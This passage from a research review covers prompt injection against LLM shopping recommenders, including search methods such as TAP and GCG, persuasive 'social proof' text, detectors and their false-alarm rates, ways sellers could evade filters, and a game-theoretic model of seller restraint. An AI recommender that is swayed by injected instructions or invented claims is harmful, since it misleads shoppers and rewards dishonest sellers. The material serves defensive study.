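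These averages include only products with a statistically significant change, so they overstate what a typical seller could expect. On the largest Llama model, social proof raised the recommendation rate by an average of 20.3 points for the three coffee machines out of ten that changed significantly. If the other seven didn't change, the average gain across all ten was about 6 points.

The same catalogues allow a rough comparison with a search. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, social proof moved coffee machines and cameras up by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 places, again counting products without a significant change as zero. In Nimase and colleagues' test, TAP moved products in these catalogues up by about 0.45 places on a model of the same size. The two studies used different prompts, and Filandrianos and colleagues counted a product's position only when the model recommended it. Neither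 gain is large, and social proof alone seems to achieve a good part of what the search did.

Claims can also influence newer models more than commands do. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tests fixed texts in several recommendation tasks. It reports that when models chose academic papers, claims of a prestigious affiliation lowered accuracy by as much as 32.5%, on Gemini 3 Pro. Embedded instructions lowered it by at most 10.5%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

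### When a search is worth its cost

A search can add little when a model already obeys a plain instruction almost every time. It could help more with a resistant model, but only if some wording works on that model. GPT-4o mini was the hardest model to influence in Nimase and colleagues' test, and TAP's texts did no better on it than an ordinary rewrite. However, TAP had searched on Llama-3.1-8B, and it might have beaten the rewrite if it had queried GPT-4o mini directly. Sometimes changing the type of text is enough to influence a model without a search. Qwen3-1.7B almost always obeyed the command when choosing between two passages, but the redefined criteria worked only 3% of the time.

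Strong rivals are another possible reason to search. If several pages carry similar instructions, a seller needs wording that beats the others, and a search could test each candidate wording against them. Nestaas and colleagues' results also suggest a limit to what a search can gain, because no seller can win a higher position if the model refuses to recommend anything.

The best evidence that a search helps comes from cases where the seller could add only a short passage that read like product copy. In those cases, TAP gained far more than a single attempt did. A seller who is free to rewrite the whole description has less to gain from TAP.

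Before running a search, a seller could test several hand-written texts. The version of TAP that Nimase and colleagues ran also tests the three unrevised texts, so it uses up to 144 answers, or 194 with a final check of 50 more. With 180 answers, a seller could test nine hand-written texts on 20 shuffled lists each. Even experienced copywriters would need such a test, because appeals to scarcity and exclusivity lowered recommendations, although marketers use them to attract buyers.

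## Detection, defences and sellers' incentives

A shopping service can check product pages before passing them to its recommender model, and demote any that seem to contain injected text. A check that catches one search method can miss another, because GCG leaves improbable strings of tokens, TAP leaves instructions or sales talk, and Rank Anything First tends to leave the same stock phrases on many pages.

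### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores each description with a small language model and flags those above a threshold. It is suited to detecting GCG's gibberish, but on a real page the surrounding description lowers the score. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each description into windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. If ten tokens with a perplexity of 30,000 follow 190 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, the whole page has a perplexity of only 29, but its last window scores 30,000.

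The operator sets the threshold by scoring honest descriptions and choosing a value that few of them exceed. On the product descriptions from the StealthRank study, Yu and colleagues needed a threshold of about 8,757 to keep false alarms to 1%. About one honest description in a hundred therefore contained a ten-token stretch so improbable under the model that its score exceeded the threshold.

Model numbers and specification lists are a likely cause of the false alarms, although the paper doesn't break them down. Even when it's clear from the context that an arbitrary three-digit number comes next, a language model can give the right one a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. A window full of such numbers would have a perplexity of about 1,000 if each number were a single token.

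A threshold that suits one catalogue may not suit another. Yu and colleagues first chose a threshold of 20,000 using Amazon listings and web passages, and their test attacks included no gibberish. It caught 22% of 1,776 published StealthRank texts and flagged one of 429 honest descriptions. A threshold set on the StealthRank products would have caught 23% to 63% of the texts, depending on the source model, with a 1% false alarm rate.

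Readable text passes perplexity filters at any practical threshold. One filter caught only 3% of CORE's step-by-step comparisons and 5% of its imitation reviews. Nimase and colleagues found that adding TAP's text to a description lowered the description's perplexity by about a quarter, so the edited pages looked more ordinary than the originals.

### Detecting instructions and sales talk

A list of commands and promotional phrases is suited to detecting the directive texts that TAP produced in 2024, but it can also flag honest sellers, who praise their products and compare them with others too. When Yu and colleagues tried a published list of 20 patterns on CORE's texts, it flagged 89% of the comparisons and 34% of the reviews, but also 20% of honest texts.

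A language model can instead judge what a text is for. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 6% of unmodified descriptions, the same share as their word list. They then replaced each flagged description with the original and measured how much of the average gain remained.

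| Text | Gain without a filter | Gain left after judge | Gain left after word list | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama-3.1-8B as attacker | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen2.5-14B as attacker | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
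| Rank Anything First | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |

Using both detectors raised the false-alarm rate to 10% and still left TAP with 30% to 46% of its gain. The two detectors caught different texts. The word list removed most of the combined rewrite's gain, while the judge worked better on rewrites with quotations. TAP's attacker model had instructions to write product copy without commands, so the table doesn't show how well either detector would catch the commands used in 2024.

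The judge flagged 60% of TAP's texts when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them but only 22% when Qwen2.5-14B did. The judge was also Qwen2.5-14B, and a model may rate text like its own as ordinary. Nimase and colleagues used no other judge, so they couldn't separate this effect from a real difference in the texts.

The judge's threshold transferred as poorly between catalogues as the perplexity threshold did. When set to give 5% false alarms on four datasets, it flagged 43% of the honest descriptions in the fifth, Kumar and Lakkaraju's dataset of coffee machines, books and cameras.

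Yu and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o mini, a more specific task. It scores each description from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: authority, social proof, scarcity, comparison with rivals and a guided story that ends in a verdict. If m is the highest of the five scores and is at least 0.65, the description's overall score is the larger of a weighted average and

0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

The system flags scores of 0.55 or more. A single device at 0.8 gives a score of 0.59, which triggers a flag, while one at 0.7 gives 0.53, which normally doesn't. A flagged product goes to the bottom of the ranking, and the system records which device caused the flag so that the seller can appeal.

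On Amazon products, the system flagged 97.5% of CORE's comparisons, all of its reviews and 1.4% of honest descriptions. Removing the authority score would have more than halved false alarms across the whole test without missing any more of CORE's texts, so honest mentions of certifications and endorsements probably caused many of them. Yu and colleagues kept the score to catch invented endorsements.

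Even a 1.4% false-positive rate would produce many false alarms in a large catalogue. If one listing in 1,000 contains injected text, the system would flag about 14 honest listings for every manipulated one. The test may also overstate the detector's performance, because GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the descriptions. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the system.

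Persuasion is also only one way to rise in a ranking. The detection system flagged 70% of rewrites with invented quotations but only 3% of those with added statistics. Its persuasion judge flagged none of the StealthRank texts, so the perplexity filter had to catch them.

### Sellers can adapt to a filter

Testing a filter only on fixed attacks overstates its protection, because sellers can change their texts once they know what it flags. For example, CORE's attacks made descriptions much longer, and a simple length check caught 80% to 87% of the attacks with 1.1% false alarms. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the check did no better than chance.

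Shortening the texts also weakened the attacks. The promoted product reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full texts. The persuasion detector, at its normal threshold, lowered the shortened texts' success rate only to between 15% and 19%. A filter can therefore force sellers to use weaker texts without catching those texts.

Neither Nimase and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues ran a search that tried to avoid their judge. A seller could add the judge's verdict to TAP's score and keep only texts that raise its product's rank without being flagged. The seller would need access to the judge or a good imitation of it.

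### Looking for repeated phrases

Fluent manipulative text can look harmless on a single page, so an operator could compare listings across its catalogue and investigate unusual phrases that recur on unrelated products. This could work against Rank Anything First, because its searches for different products converged on similar wording. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* reports the repetition but doesn't test a detector based on it.

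The closest measured result comes from an earlier version of SCI-Defense, which combined its persuasion score with a measure of similarity between the products competing for the same query. At about the same false-alarm rate, it blocked 348 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product into the top three, while the version without the similarity measure blocked 449. Most manipulated listings weren't unusually similar to their rivals, so the added measure lowered their scores, sometimes below the threshold.

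That test compared one manipulated product with unmanipulated competitors. A check across the whole catalogue might do better, because repeated phrases would appear in many manipulated listings. It would still need to allow for legitimate repetition, since manufacturers reuse their own copy and several shops may sell the same item.

### Changing what the recommender model reads

Some defences don't require the operator to identify the injected text. One is to have the model rank the products several times, with the products listed in a different random order each time, and combine the results. This should weaken a text that works only with one order, such as the first texts Kumar and Lakkaraju found with GCG, but it can strengthen a text optimised over shuffled orders.

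Combining rankings from several random product orders can make weak injected text less effective and strong injected text more effective. Suppose an operator ranks the products in ten independent random orders and uses each product's median rank. A product needs at least six first places for a median of 1. If injected text puts a product first in 30% of orders, the product has a 5% chance of reaching that median, and if the text puts it first in 70% of orders, the chance is 85%.

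Nimase and colleagues ranked products this way in all their measurements, so TAP achieved its gains there despite the shuffling. Shuffling removes much of the distortion from position, but it requires ten rankings per query and doesn't stop a text that works in most product orders.

Keeping the ranking prompt private may do more against gradient searches. Nimase and colleagues scored texts from StealthRank's released program using both that program's test and their own. The average gain was 0.25 on the program's test and 0.05 on theirs. Their test changed the prompt, the chat template and the way of combining product orders, so the drop can't be attributed to the prompt alone. TAP gets around a private prompt by querying the system that uses it.

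An operator can also rewrite or shorten every description before ranking. Yu and colleagues compared both options with their detector on 240 CORE attacks.

| Defence | Promoted product in top three | Honest products pushed out of top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | none |
| Paraphrasing every description | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Cutting every description to 500 characters | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Demoting flagged products | 0.4% | 0.6% |

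Cutting descriptions short probably worked because CORE adds its text after the original description, which typically runs to more than 1,000 characters. A seller could avoid this defence by putting the injected text first.

Paraphrasing worked better than the detector against rewrites that don't argue openly. It stopped 35 of 51 successful manipulative rewrites, while the detector stopped 10. But of the 44 products that had reached the top three through legitimate improvements in style, paraphrasing pushed out 30 and the detector pushed out none.

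A stricter option is to extract fixed fields, such as price, capacity and rating, and rank the products on those alone. Injected prose would then not reach the recommender model, unless the program that extracts the fields followed instructions in that prose. The ranking would also ignore anything a shopper cares about that has no field. Neither Nimase and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues measured how well this defence protects against manipulation or how much it reduces ranking quality.

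### Changing the model

In 2024, two groups of researchers tried to train models to treat retrieved text as data. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to ignore commands in the data. Researchers at OpenAI used an instruction hierarchy, training a model to give the operator's instructions priority over those in retrieved text. Both methods address prompt injection in general, and their original evaluations don't measure product rankings.

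Such training could help against commands, but sales copy is harder to exclude because the recommender model has to base its choice partly on product descriptions. A model that ignored every embedded instruction could still recommend a product because of a false claim in its description. *E-GEO*, however, reports that with a simple defence its ranking models rewarded better content rather than manipulation. It tested only a fixed set of attacks, so a search might still find wording that gets past the defence.

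Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, train the ranking step instead of the model that writes the answer. Their task is choosing web sources to cite, not products to recommend. They start with a small ranking model, freeze its weights and train a small add-on using original pages, manipulated versions of the same pages and other honest pages. For each page d, they measure how training changes its ranking probability:

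r(d) = log(probability after training / probability before training)

Training raises r for honest pages relative to manipulated ones. If an original page goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and its manipulated version goes from 0.4 to 0.1, r is 0.41 for the original and −1.39 for the manipulated version. A further term penalises differences in r between two honest pages, so that the add-on doesn't change their order.

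A second stage gives the answering model written guidance on which sources to trust. Together, the two stages lowered the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2% across seven kinds of rewriting, while preserving 94.1% of the model's use of honest sources. The method needed only 36 training cases, but its performance on product lists is unknown.

Another option is to use a different kind of model. Yin and colleagues found that Flan-T5 resisted injected instructions. They also measured its ranking quality with nDCG@10, which compares the top ten results with human relevance judgements and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. In a harsh test, they injected an instruction into every irrelevant passage among 100 candidates.

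| Ranking model | nDCG@10 without injections | nDCG@10 with injections |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 to 0.714 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.283 to 0.479 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 to 0.247 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 to 0.297 |

Flan-T5-XL's ranking scores were only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than those of the larger models and slightly higher than those of Gemma-3-4B, which is similar in size. It can't write a valid ordered list, but Yin and colleagues built the ranking by repeatedly prompting it to pick the best of four passages. A shop could rank products this way and have another model write the answer in that order. The injections were fixed texts, though, and a search aimed at Flan-T5 might find more effective ones.

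Scoring each product separately doesn't remove the problem either. Nimase and colleagues tested a model that compares one description at a time with the query. TAP's texts gained 0.129 on this model, even though they were optimised on Llama-3.1-8B. StealthRank's texts gained 0.115, more than they did on any of the language models, perhaps because they repeat product words.

### When sellers hold back

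A defence also changes what sellers gain by manipulating rankings. Competing injections left every seller worse off, which Nestaas and colleagues described as a prisoner's dilemma. Xiyang Hu, who also co-authored the StealthRank, Rank Anything First and *GEO-Bench* papers, models this dilemma mathematically in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025).

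Two identical sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. Each decides whether to attack, which costs c and succeeds with probability p. A lone successful attacker takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β, because shoppers trust the answers less. Otherwise, they split the full market. The expected payoffs are:

- **Both hold back:** R = 1/2 each.
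- **One attacks:** T = (1 + p)/2 − c for the attacker and S = (1 − p)/2 for the other.
- **Both attack:** Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c each.

With p = 0.5, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4, the payoffs are R = 0.5, T = 0.70, S = 0.25 and Q = 0.375. Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both attack than when neither does.

Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Hu first assumes that a single attack leads both sellers to attack in every later period. A seller values income in the next period at δ times income now, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while attacking is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). Restraint lasts if

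δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

In the example, restraint requires both sellers to have a δ of at least 0.62. Doubling the attack cost to 0.10 lowers this threshold to 0.46. A smaller β also lowers it, because it makes a future of mutual attacks less attractive.

The success probability can affect sellers' incentives in either direction. The next table keeps c = 0.05 and β = 0.4 and uses δ = 0.6, which makes restraint worth 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 to sellers.

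| Success probability p | First-period payoff from attacking | Later payoff per period | Total value of attacking | δ needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.438 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 1.26 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.207 | 1.21 | 0.58 |

A filter that cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5 makes these sellers start attacking. Each attack gains less at first, but the retaliation that follows also does less damage. The filter would have to cut the chance to about 0.38 or less for restraint to be more profitable again.

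Hu also describes "futile" defences. If sellers can choose the strength of their attacks, those in the example would choose p = 0.56, so a filter that capped p at 0.7 would change nothing. This holds only if the rival matches the chosen strength when it retaliates. If instead each seller chose independently and stronger attacks cost no more, both would choose the cap, because a higher success probability always helps the seller who has it. Lowering the cap could then encourage attacks, as in the table.

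### Do the assumptions fit real sellers?

The result that weaker attacks can encourage attacking depends on permanent retaliation. Hu also considers tit-for-tat, in which a seller answers an attack with one attack of its own and then returns to restraint. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p. With c = 0.05, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the required δ from 0.89 to 0.80, so the same filter makes restraint easier.

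Attack costs are probably lower than those used to calibrate the model. Hu estimates them from the $15, $50 and $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent with three providers over their whole study, but a TAP search for one product cost at most about $9. If a period's market is worth $1,000, c is about 0.009 rather than 0.45. With permanent retaliation and β = 0.4, the δ needed for restraint is 0.64 at p = 0.9, 0.74 at p = 0.5 and 0.81 at p = 0.2. When attacks are cheap, partial filters make restraint harder over most of the range, although shoppers may still benefit because each attack succeeds less often.

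Hu calibrates the success probability p from the average rank r on a list of K products, using the formula (K − r)/(K − 1). With this formula, a useless text with an average rank of 5.5 on a list of ten would appear to succeed half of the time. The formula gives 0.80 to 0.95 for StealthRank's 2025 results, but that method did little better than chance in the 2026 re-test.

The model also assumes that each seller knows for certain whether the other attacked. This is harder for real sellers to tell, because rankings vary from one answer to the next and persuasive injected text can look like ordinary advertising. Hu treats perfect information as the best case for restraint, since a seller who can't identify an attacker can't reliably punish one. Restraint is also harder to enforce where a seller can close one marketplace account and open another.

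Penalties are more dependable than partial filtering in this model because a higher attack cost makes restraint easier under both kinds of retaliation. If an operator catches half of all attacks and imposes a penalty worth 0.1 on each seller it catches, the expected cost of attacking rises by 0.05, which lowers the required δ from 0.62 to 0.46 in the first example. But if a detector flags 14 honest listings for every manipulated one, the operator would need to review each flag before penalising anyone.
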